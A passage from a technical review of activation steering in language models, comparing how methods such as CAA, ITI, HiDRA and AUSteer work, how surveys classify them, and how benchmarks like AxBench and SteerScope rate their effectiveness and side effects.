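REVEAL still adds a vector to the model's activations and mainly changes where the vector comes from. Du and colleagues had a frontier model attempt each task four times, replayed the records in a smaller model, and matched moments from successful runs with similar moments from failed ones. For each moment, they averaged the activations at the start and end of the response and subtracted the activation just before the response. The vector is the average difference in these values between successful and failed runs. On 89 command-line tasks, a steered 27-billion-parameter model solved 35, compared with 32 for a baseline adapted from CAA and 30 without steering. The gap is small,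 and the runs used to build the vector came from the same set of tasks as the test.

HiDRA changes the operation in a less obvious way. Pham and colleagues multiply the activation h by a large random matrix A, apply a function σ that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones, add the vector, and then undo both steps:

h′ = A⁺σ⁻¹(σ(Ah) + α·d)

A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, which reverses multiplication by A, and d is the difference-in-means computed after applying A and σ. If σ left every number unchanged, d would equal A(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the ordinary means of the two groups. Since multiplying by A⁺A changes nothing, the formula would reduce to h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋), which is ordinary steering. The method therefore differs from CAA only in its use of σ.

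Suppose each activation is a single number, and one group of examples has the activations −1 and 1 while the other has −3 and 3. Both means are 0, so ordinary difference-in-means gives a vector of zero. If σ halves negative numbers, the groups become −0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.25, and −1.5 and 3, with a mean of 0.75. σ has turned the difference in spread into a difference in means.

Feng and colleagues call AUSteer activation steering, but it multiplies selected numbers in the activation instead of adding a fixed vector. To select them, it counts how often each number is higher, or lower, in the positive example of a pair, and keeps the most consistent ones. In the toy model, the two contrast pairs had the differences (2, 0, −1) and (0, 2, −1), so only the third number moves the same way in both pairs. If AUSteer keeps just that number and has a strength of 0.5, it halves it, and the activation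 (1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 0.5). Adding the difference-in-means vector at the same strength gives (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), which has the same third number. But if the third number starts at −1, AUSteer raises it to −0.5, while the vector lowers it to −1.5.

When a number that AUSteer multiplies feeds into a weight matrix W, scaling it by a constant at every token has the same effect as scaling one column of W. AUSteer is therefore equivalent to a change in W, like LoRA, rather than to a new bias.

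HiDRA, ASA and REVEAL are all described as "training-free", a phrase close to the "without optimization" that Turner's team used in 2023. All three groups use "training-free" to mean that the steered model's weights stay fixed, but they differ in what other fitting they allow. HiDRA needs only a random matrix and some averages. Du and colleagues select their examples using matrices that others had already fitted to the model. Wang and colleagues fit a classifier and several probes on labelled data, which Turner's team would have counted as machine optimization.

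## How literature reviews sort the same methods

A literature review has to classify the methods it covers, so it should settle whether two of these names mean the same thing. Several reviews since 2023 cover activation steering, but they approach it from different fields. The Plug and Play Language Model, Subramani and colleagues' steering vectors, activation addition, ITI, representation engineering and CAA can each be a main example in one review and missing from another.

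### A taxonomy built on representations

Wehner and colleagues give the most detailed classification. They define representation engineering (RepE) as any technique that changes a model's internal representations to control its behaviour in relation to some concept. A concept can be anything people understand, such as a behaviour, a task, a piece of knowledge or a personality trait. They drew detailed information from more than 130 papers, and say the survey was needed because over 100 papers had appeared within a year and no one had organised them. An appendix describes how they searched for and selected papers.

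Their main rule is that a method has to act on a model's intermediate representations without fully replacing them. This excludes soft prompting, which trains artificial input vectors, and activation patching, which swaps in activations from another run. It also excludes decoding methods such as FUDGE.

They describe every remaining method as a pipeline with two steps:

identification: RI(M, S) → o

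control: RC(F, o, M, x) → y

In the first step, the researcher takes a model M and a set of texts S, and derives a "concept operator" o, which stands for the model's representation of the concept. In the second, a steering function F uses o to change the model's activations or weights, so that a new input x produces a controlled output y. In CAA, for example, S is the set of questions with their answer letters, o is the averaged difference, F adds c·o to the activations, x is the user's request and y is the steered reply. (The abstract lists a third component, "operationalization", between these two. It covers assumptions about geometry, such as whether a concept is a straight direction, which a vector can describe, or a fuzzy cluster, which needs a matrix.)

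Wehner and colleagues sort methods mainly by how researchers find o:

- Input reading means running the model on chosen texts, recording its activations and calculating o from them.
- Output optimization means scoring the model's outputs and adjusting activations until the score improves.
- Unsupervised feature learning means extracting many directions first, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and then working out which concept each one matches.

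Four of the six works fall under input reading. Activation addition subtracts the activations of a single pair of prompts, CAA subtracts mean activations, and Zou and colleagues apply principal component analysis to activation differences. ITI is the example of limiting an intervention to attention heads where a probe is accurate. Subramani and colleagues' search for a vector that reproduces a sentence is classed as output optimization. The classification therefore separates two kinds of "steering vector", which most paper introductions fail to do.

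The review is less fair to Subramani and colleagues' use of their vectors. Wehner and colleagues write that this approach trains one operator per input and doesn't generalize, and that Konen and colleagues overcame this in 2024 by averaging the operators. But Subramani and colleagues had already averaged their sentence vectors in their 2022 sentiment experiment. Konen and colleagues may still have gone further, because the earlier team added the result only to the vector of an existing sentence.

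The taxonomy's boundaries are unclear for the Plug and Play Language Model. Its gradient search closely matches the description of output optimization, but it computes a new shift for every token, so it leaves no operator to reuse on a new input. The exclusion of decoding methods would also rule it out if we follow Zhang and colleagues' 2022 survey, which groups it with methods that act on the model's output during generation.

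### How wide is "activation steering"?

In this taxonomy, activation steering is one of two ways to carry out the control step. A steering function can modify activations each time the model runs or modify weights once. Wehner and colleagues describe seven kinds of operation on activations, including adding a vector (the most popular), removing an activation's component along a vector, rotating the activation, and multiplying it by a matrix before adding a vector. They count training, for example of a small adapter, and direct edits as ways to modify weights.

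Wehner and colleagues don't keep to this meaning throughout. In their introduction, they say they include, "in addition to Activation Steering", methods that change weights, methods that optimize for outputs and methods that aren't based on vectors. Taken literally, this places Subramani and colleagues, who introduced the term "steering vector", outside activation steering. A few pages later, Wehner and colleagues write that others sometimes use "activation steering" as another name for the whole field. Depending on the page, a reader may therefore find a narrow, an intermediate or a very broad meaning of the term.

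Wehner and colleagues also use "representation engineering" differently from Zou and colleagues. They extended the name to other groups' methods and still included changes to weights. Zou and colleagues had treated reading as half of the programme, with monitoring as a goal in its own right, but Wehner and colleagues' definition requires control, so finding a representation counts only as a step towards steering it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, which came out in the same year, covers both reading and control. Its acknowledgments thank AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering AI safety research, so that survey came out of the alignment community.

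### Six works, three classifications

Barez and colleagues start from mechanistic interpretability and ask whether it makes AI systems safer. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark rather than a review, but its related work section is a useful comparison because it sorts steering methods into explicit families.

| Work | Wehner and colleagues | *FaithSteer-BENCH* | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
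| Plug and Play Language Model | Out of scope, if counted as a decoding method | Absent from the families | Absent |
| Subramani and colleagues | Output optimization | Optimization- or intervention-based | Absent |
| Activation addition | Input reading: difference between one pair | Activation addition or contrastive difference | Evidence that models represent concepts linearly |
| ITI | Input reading: probes choose the attention heads | Linear direction from internal representations | Absent from the sections on steering |
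| RepE (Zou and colleagues) | Input reading: principal component analysis | Linear direction from internal representations | Absent, although a section heading uses the name |
| CAA | Input reading: difference-in-means | Activation addition or contrastive difference | Activation steering: difference-in-means |

*FaithSteer-BENCH* groups methods more by the papers' names and lineages than by their arithmetic, and its families overlap. ITI's best-performing direction was a difference-in-means, which is a contrastive difference, and Zou and colleagues also begin by subtracting activations in pairs. Activation addition and CAA, in turn, both derive a linear direction from internal representations. CAA calculates its vector more like ITI than like activation addition, yet the classification separates CAA from ITI. The name "optimization- or intervention-based" also does little to distinguish a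 family, because every method in the table that steers a model intervenes on it.

Barez and colleagues' review cites two of the six works for different reasons. CAA is their source for difference-in-means steering and for results on reducing sycophancy. They cite the activation addition paper as support for the linear representation hypothesis, which concerns how models store concepts, so a reader who knows the paper only from this review would not learn that it introduced a method of control.

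They warn that steering a behaviour successfully doesn't explain it, because one vector can affect several features at once or work through an unintended route. They also report that vectors often lose their effect on tasks related to the one the examples came from, and they recommend using steering alongside other modifications rather than as a safety measure on its own. Interpretability researchers would naturally raise these concerns, whereas someone reviewing text generation would more likely ask whether CAA beats a decoding method at the same task.

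*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) puts steering in the same category but gives it a larger role. It proposes a pipeline in which researchers find the relevant part of a model, intervene on it, and use the result to improve alignment, capability or efficiency. Its stated aim is to turn interpretability from an observational science into one that intervenes. The survey appeared in *Findings of ACL*, which had published Subramani and colleagues' paper four years earlier, so papers in NLP venues don't necessarily classify steering as controllable text generation.

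Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, take up that pipeline and describe activation steering as part of "actionable" interpretability. They sort the works differently, by the text from which researchers record activations. Zou and colleagues and CAA use both a prompt and an answer, research on refusal uses only the prompt, and some work on writing style uses only the answer. Ye, Ran and colleagues tested these choices on three models and four kinds of task, adding the vectors in the same way each time and keeping the best result over many layers and strengths.

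| Text recorded | Activation used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 47.6% |
| Prompt only | Average over tokens | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 24.8% |
| Prompt and answer | Average over tokens | 42.6% |
| Answer only | Last token | 21.6% |
| Answer only | Average over tokens | 19.8% |

The best source of activations gave more than twice the success rate of the worst. These rates were reached after a search for good settings, so ordinary use would probably give lower ones. They also don't rank the named methods, since CAA, for instance, reads activations at a single answer letter and not at the end of a written reply. But they are good evidence that two papers can share a category, such as difference-in-means, and still differ in a detail that matters a great deal. Wehner and colleagues list the text and the token position among the choices researchers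 make, but their main categories don't depend on either.

### Where the history begins

In their introduction, Wehner and colleagues call representation engineering a new paradigm and cite papers by Turner and colleagues and by Li and colleagues as the initial work on activation steering. Both projects date from 2023, although the survey cites the first as 2024. The chapter on output optimization repeatedly cites a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues, so the survey's taxonomy includes earlier work than its history does.

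Ye and colleagues list Subramani and colleagues first among prior work, and *FaithSteer-BENCH* also includes them. Both accounts of steering therefore go back to an NLP paper, but one from only a year before the forum post, and neither mentions the Plug and Play Language Model.

Barez and colleagues go back much further, to a 1969 study by Minsky and Papert of what early neural networks could represent. They also cover Hinton's 1986 work on concepts spread across many units, and the NLP studies that trained probes on language models' activations, which flourished between 2016 and 2019. They argue that making such connections explicit helps distinguish new developments from old ideas in new settings, which is close to what jsteinhardt had asked of the forum. They trace sparse autoencoders thoroughly, back to research on sparse coding from the 1990s, but they don't trace steering to any earlier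 NLP work. Their reference list includes neither Subramani and colleagues nor the Plug and Play paper.

Surveys of controllable text generation are a more natural place to find the earlier work behind these methods. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) covers the same field as the 2022 survey. It cites PREADD, several other methods for controlling a model as it chooses each token, contrastive prefixes, and the paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback.

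### What a single search term misses

The papers a title search returns depend heavily on the search term. A search for "representation engineering" returns Zou and colleagues' paper, the two 2025 surveys and the tool-calling method ASA, but none of the other five works. A search for "steering" returns the papers by Subramani, Turner and Panickssery and their colleagues, but not ITI, Zou and colleagues' paper, or the Plug and Play Language Model. "Activation steering", the most neutral name, is in none of these six titles, though searching for it does return recent work such as the paper by Ye and colleagues.

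The NLP terms are no more reliable for searching. The reference list of *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* contains titles with "controllable text generation", "controlled text generation" and "controllable natural language generation". An exact search for "controllable text generation" would miss PREADD, whose title uses "controlled". The same list includes *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, which is a different paper from the plug-and-play paper by Dathathri and colleagues.

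Searching full texts helps with recent papers, since many mention several names in their introductions. It doesn't help with papers older than the term, so a search for "representation engineering" won't lead directly to the 2019 Plug and Play paper. Following citations of the 2022 paper that introduced "steering vector" misses several recent papers that use the term without citing that paper. Someone checking whether a steering idea is new should probably search for "steering", "representation engineering", "inference-time intervention" and both spellings of controlled generation, then look through the methods listed under decoding in a controllable-generation survey.

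### Which name should cover the field?

The disagreement over an umbrella term is partly about which methods belong together. The next table applies four definitions to five cases. The "Activation steering" column uses the plain meaning of the term, changing a model's output by changing its activations while it runs.

| Case | RepE, as Wehner and colleagues define it | RepE, as Barez and colleagues define it | Activation steering | Controllable text generation |
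|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed vector to activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it targets an attribute of the text |
| LoRRA, which trains weights towards chosen activations | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it targets an attribute of the text |
| Zou and colleagues' lie detector, which only reads activations | No | No | No | No |
| The Plug and Play Language Model | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
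| PREADD, which changes output scores | No | No | No | Yes |

The two definitions of representation engineering conflict over LoRRA, which changes a model's weights. Wehner and colleagues chose the name because it lets them include such changes, while Barez and colleagues define it as altering representations directly "rather than via model weight modification". Both definitions exclude the lie detector, although it was part of the work that gave the field its name. Barez and colleagues discuss such detectors separately, as mechanistic monitoring.

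The best argument for the broad version of RepE is that separating activation changes from weight changes can put identical interventions in different categories. Adding the same vector at every position has exactly the effect of changing a bias, and Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their two kinds of steering function harder to tell apart. A review that covered only run-time changes would include ITI as Li and colleagues first ran it but exclude the edited Llama 2 model they released, whose weights contain the same shift. The broad version also covers matrices, rotations and learned adapters, which "adding a vector" doesn't describe.

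A category as broad as RepE makes general claims harder to support. Wehner and colleagues write in their introduction that RepE requires no training, and they list the ability to turn it on and off as an advantage. Neither claim holds for a method that trains an adapter and merges it into the model, and they later note that some steering functions require retraining. They also write that none of the methods needs additional inference steps, which is hard to reconcile with the extra computation that Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors need for each answer. Such claims are mostly true of adding a fixed vector. "Representation engineering" is also in the title of Zou and colleagues' paper, so readers can't always tell whether an author means the methods in that paper or the whole category.

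Ye and colleagues use "activation steering" for the work of Subramani, Turner, Li, Zou, Panickssery and their colleagues. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) treats representation engineering as one method of activation steering, alongside activation addition and ITI. The survey by Wehner and colleagues does the reverse, making activation steering a part of representation engineering. The term "activation steering" is neutral and indicates where and when the intervention happens. Taken literally, it covers the Plug and Play Language Model. It excludes LoRRA, which makes it less useful for comparing ways to change representations. It also separates steering from monitoring, though the two often rely on the same directions.

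Classifying the methods as controllable text generation makes it easier to compare each one with others that do the same job, whatever their mechanism. Turner and colleagues found out how strong those rival methods were only when they ran such comparisons. It is also the only one of the four categories that clearly covers both the Plug and Play Language Model and PREADD. But the category is so broad that it groups vector addition with reinforcement learning and prefix training, so readers learn little from it about how a method works. It also fits some uses of steering badly, such as adding a direction to find out what a model represents or steering a model to call a tool at the right moment, because neither aims to control an attribute of the text.

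Each field can also treat the other as a subcategory. The 2022 survey classified a method that shifts activations as a form of controllable text generation, while Wehner and colleagues list controlled text generation as one application of RepE, alongside ethics, task execution and interpretability. Both choices are defensible, since the 2022 survey groups papers by goal and Wehner and colleagues group them by mechanism.

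"Activation steering" seems the best of these terms for deciding whether two papers describe the same kind of intervention, provided that authors say when they also mean changes to weights. A review of everything researchers do with representations has good reason to prefer RepE, but it should say which of its general claims apply to methods that train or edit the model.

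## Testing the named methods side by side

By late 2024, people working on steering were complaining, on the Alignment Forum and elsewhere, that researchers judged most methods on datasets made for them. The 2023 groups fit this description well, with tests ranging from wedding words to TruthfulQA to A/B questions about a model's behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* adds that methods that do well on multiple-choice and simplified tasks often disappoint under closer testing, where a vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

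When each method was tested separately, nobody could tell whether methods with different names performed differently. Since 2025, several groups have run many methods on the same tasks.

### How AxBench works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around two open Google models, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It steers the smaller model at layers 10 and 20 and the larger at layers 20 and 31, with 500 concepts in each setting. The concepts are short descriptions, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations", taken from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues sparse autoencoder features. Language models wrote most of the descriptions.

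For each concept, the procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini answers 72 ordinary instructions and works the concept into each answer.
2. The model to be steered answers 72 instructions normally. These are the negative examples.
3. Each method finds its vector, or trains its weights, on this material.
4. The steered model answers ten new instructions at 14 different strengths. Five of the instructions serve to pick the best strength, and the other five supply the score.

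GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contains the concept (C), whether it relates to the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't raise its score by forcing the concept into gibberish.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects a concept in text. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

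For each concept, the steering vector from a sparse autoencoder is one direction in its learned dictionary. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction from the labelled examples, training it both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. The prompting baseline puts an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the request.

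| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
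| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

These are averages over the four settings, except for full fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the smaller model at layer 10 (0.633 against 0.698), but on the larger model it scored 0.63 at best, against about 1.07 for prompting. Difference-in-means had a modest lead over the sparse autoencoder, beating it on 59% of concepts with ties counted as half, but both methods did badly.

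The probe detected concepts nearly as well as the best method but steered worse than almost all the others. In 2023, Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues each found that a direction can classify well and steer poorly, and the result now holds across hundreds of concepts.

### What a row stands for

AxBench has no rows for activation addition, ITI or CAA. Its difference-in-means row is closest to ITI and CAA, since ITI's "mass mean shift" and CAA's vector are also differences between mean activations. Wu and colleagues credit the method to Marks and Tegmark in their methods section and to image researchers in their historical appendix. AxBench's version averages activations over all tokens of the example texts and adds the vector to the residual stream, whereas CAA takes activations only at an answer letter and ITI shifts activations in 48 attention heads. Ye and colleagues found that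 the choice of text and token alone can more than double a vector's success rate, so CAA or ITI might score higher or lower than the 0.239 that AxBench's version scored.

The row for linear artificial tomography has the opposite problem, because it uses Zou and colleagues' name for a different procedure. Zou and colleagues subtracted activations in matched pairs, whereas Wu and colleagues shuffled all the activations and paired them at random. If the positive and negative groups are the same size, about half of the random pairs contain two positives or two negatives, and the differences within those pairs carry no information about the concept. This may partly explain the low score.

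"Supervised steering vector" is a new name for a method close to Subramani and colleagues' gradient search, but the target is a set of responses about a concept instead of one sentence.

LoReFT is activation steering in the plain sense, since it trains a small intervention on the model's activations and leaves the weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues instead count it among the fine-tuning baselines, and conclude that steering is "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning. On the smaller model, LoReFT performed about as well as prompting, scoring 0.701 against 0.698 at layer 10 and 0.722 against 0.731 at layer 20. Counting it as steering would make the conclusion about steering considerably less negative, at least for the smaller model.

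### The reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels partly explained the sparse autoencoders' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) and reported much better results, but they changed several things at once.

The main change was to the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen used 11 question-and-answer sites from the Stack Exchange network, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their posts by subject. They matched autoencoder features to these tags, so a feature that is often active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others gets the label "baseball". They dropped rare tags, as well as features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

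They also steered differently. Wu and colleagues added the feature's direction v to the activation, while Jørgensen and Hansen "clamped" the feature, which means setting its strength to a chosen value α whatever it was before:

h′ = h + (α − z)·v

Here z is the feature's activation before steering. With α = 300, the method adds 300v where the feature is inactive and 250v where z is 50. Both procedures are called steering with a sparse autoencoder. Clamping probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Wu and colleagues had tried it and found it worse than adding (0.088 against 0.165).

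It is less clear that the studies differed in how they chose the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, whereas they picked one for each. But Wu and colleagues state in the AxBench paper that they picked the strength separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use a different amount of evidence, with 20 responses at each of 20 strengths, as well as different layers (17 and 32) and sparser autoencoders.

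As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels, and the scores were about as low as in AxBench. So most of the gain seems to come from how the features were chosen and labelled.

With the new labels, the autoencoders matched AxBench's LoRA scores (about 0.6 on this model) on several of the sites. They still fell short of prompting, which weakens the claim in the paper's full title that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because the model understood the simpler wording better. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on these labels but took the LoRA and difference-in-means scores from AxBench, where the concepts were random and the descriptions clumsier, so those methods might also have scored higher on simple labels like "baseball".

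Their selection also tests something different from AxBench. It shows that some features steer well towards simple subjects, which is less useful to someone who needs a particular concept and finds no feature for it. They did not manage to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model well with the same method. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see its value mainly in research.

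### The same method on many models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, ACL 2025) suggests that steering methods that work on one model often fail on another. The study tested three published methods, originally tried on a handful of models, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

One method, DoLa, compares the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It does not change the activations. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test, it raised the accuracy of the first 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 26% to 32%. The original paper reported results only for that first Llama family. Among the other nine models, only Pythia clearly improved, and the largest Qwen model fell from 44% to 39%.

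The other two methods try to compress worked examples into a vector, so that the model can do a task without seeing the examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the method adds it to an activation. A task vector, in Hendel and colleagues' sense, replaces the activation. The largest survey of the field, by Wehner and colleagues, defines representation engineering to exclude methods that fully replace activations, so it would leave out task vectors even though a paper on "steering methods" can include them.

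Da Silva and colleagues used 11 small tasks, such as finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words, and compared each result with the same model's accuracy when given five examples in its prompt. The table shows the share of model-and-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least half, or at least 90%, of that accuracy.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
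| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search for settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

These figures use the best layer for each combination, so they show the methods at their best. They are not direct evidence about activation addition, ITI or CAA, which Da Silva and colleagues did not test. But they are a good reason to doubt any ranking based on one model family, such as AxBench's, which uses Gemma 2.

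Da Silva and colleagues complain that much interpretability research behind such methods spreads through "informal channels such as blog posts", with exciting results and little formal evaluation. Their complaint resembles the one Dan H and jsteinhardt made on the forum, but it fits these examples poorly. DoLa and task vectors were both published at peer-reviewed conferences, where reviewers evidently accepted tests on a few models.

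### Counting the side effects

AxBench penalises a method for garbled or irrelevant answers, but not for making the model worse at arithmetic or easier to misuse. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues released a broader suite, SteerScope, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* It covers 19 steering methods and four baselines (two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning) on the same two Gemma models, at layer 20. It draws on AxBench's set of 500 concepts, with new training pairs in which both answers respond to the same instruction.

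SteerScope has 15 measures. One checks whether the concept appears. Eleven cover side effects on fluency, relevance to the instruction, general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, precise instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The last three cover other languages and dependence on the training data. Yang and colleagues average the eleven side effects into one number, where 0.10 means the measures fell by an average of 10% of their range. Li and colleagues set out to improve scores on TruthfulQA, while SteerScope uses it to check for accidental harm.

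No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects. The best example is A-PSR, the all-layer version of the method in *Steer Like the LLM*, which raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2, more than prompting did, with an average side effect of 0.12. The finding doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both concept strength and side effects. That share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger when the weights were concentrated on a few measures.

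The next table comes from their test of whether steering still works in other languages, which covered 50 concepts on the smaller model. The first three columns show changes in AxBench-style ratings on English requests. The last column shows the share of the overall gain that remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Kept in other languages |
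|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Yang and colleagues left out ten methods whose overall gain was below 0.1, including linear artificial tomography, the sparse autoencoders, and two of the new names from 2026, HiDRA and AUSteer. Difference-in-means is the only steering method in the full table that involves no training. So the distinction Turner's team drew in 2023 between finding a vector with and without optimization does predict performance here, but the methods that use optimization do better, and the team had hoped to avoid it. HiDRA and AUSteer may do better on the tasks their inventors chose, most of which did not involve bringing up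 a given subject.

Methods with the same name can perform very differently across test suites, as the supervised steering vector did. In AxBench, it scored 0.001 out of 2 on the smaller model at layer 20, the lowest score of any method. In SteerScope, it was selected at the same layer and moved the concept score more than twice as far as difference-in-means did. The two suites use different training examples, and the details of the training may also differ.

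The catalogue at the back of SteerScope separates the named methods more finely than its experiments can. It gives difference-in-means, CAA and linear artificial tomography separate entries, but marks them identically on all the mechanisms it lists. It puts ITI in a different family, with the methods that need optimization, although ITI's best direction came from simple subtraction. The catalogue does not include activation addition.

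SteerScope reuses AxBench's judge. When the judge was checked for AxBench, its ratings correlated with those of five people at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge's ratings therefore match a person's about as well as another person's would, but that agreement is only moderate. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers full of the word "hypertrophy" that the judge had scored 0 for the concept "training".

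### Which baselines are now standard

Prompting is now a routine baseline. It is the main one in AxBench and SteerScope, which also include fine-tuning, and *Steering off Course* compares steering against prompts with worked examples. These comparisons address the objection that forum readers raised about CAA in January 2024.

Methods from controllable text generation have not returned to these comparisons in the same way. Neither AxBench nor SteerScope includes FUDGE, PREADD, Language Model Arithmetic or the Plug and Play Language Model, even though Wu and colleagues write in their historical appendix that Subramani and colleagues proposed steering vectors for controllable text generation. Like these methods, DoLa works on output probabilities, but Da Silva and colleagues tested it for making models more factual. Readers who want a direct comparison between a 2023 steering method and decoding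 methods still have to go to Turner and colleagues' conference submission, where activation addition showed no robust advantage on toxicity.

PREADD, at least, would be easy to add to AxBench, because it needs only a model and an extra instruction, and AxBench already has an instruction for each of its concepts. PREADD's strength is also adjustable, which Yang and colleagues still see as the main advantage of steering over an ordinary prompt.
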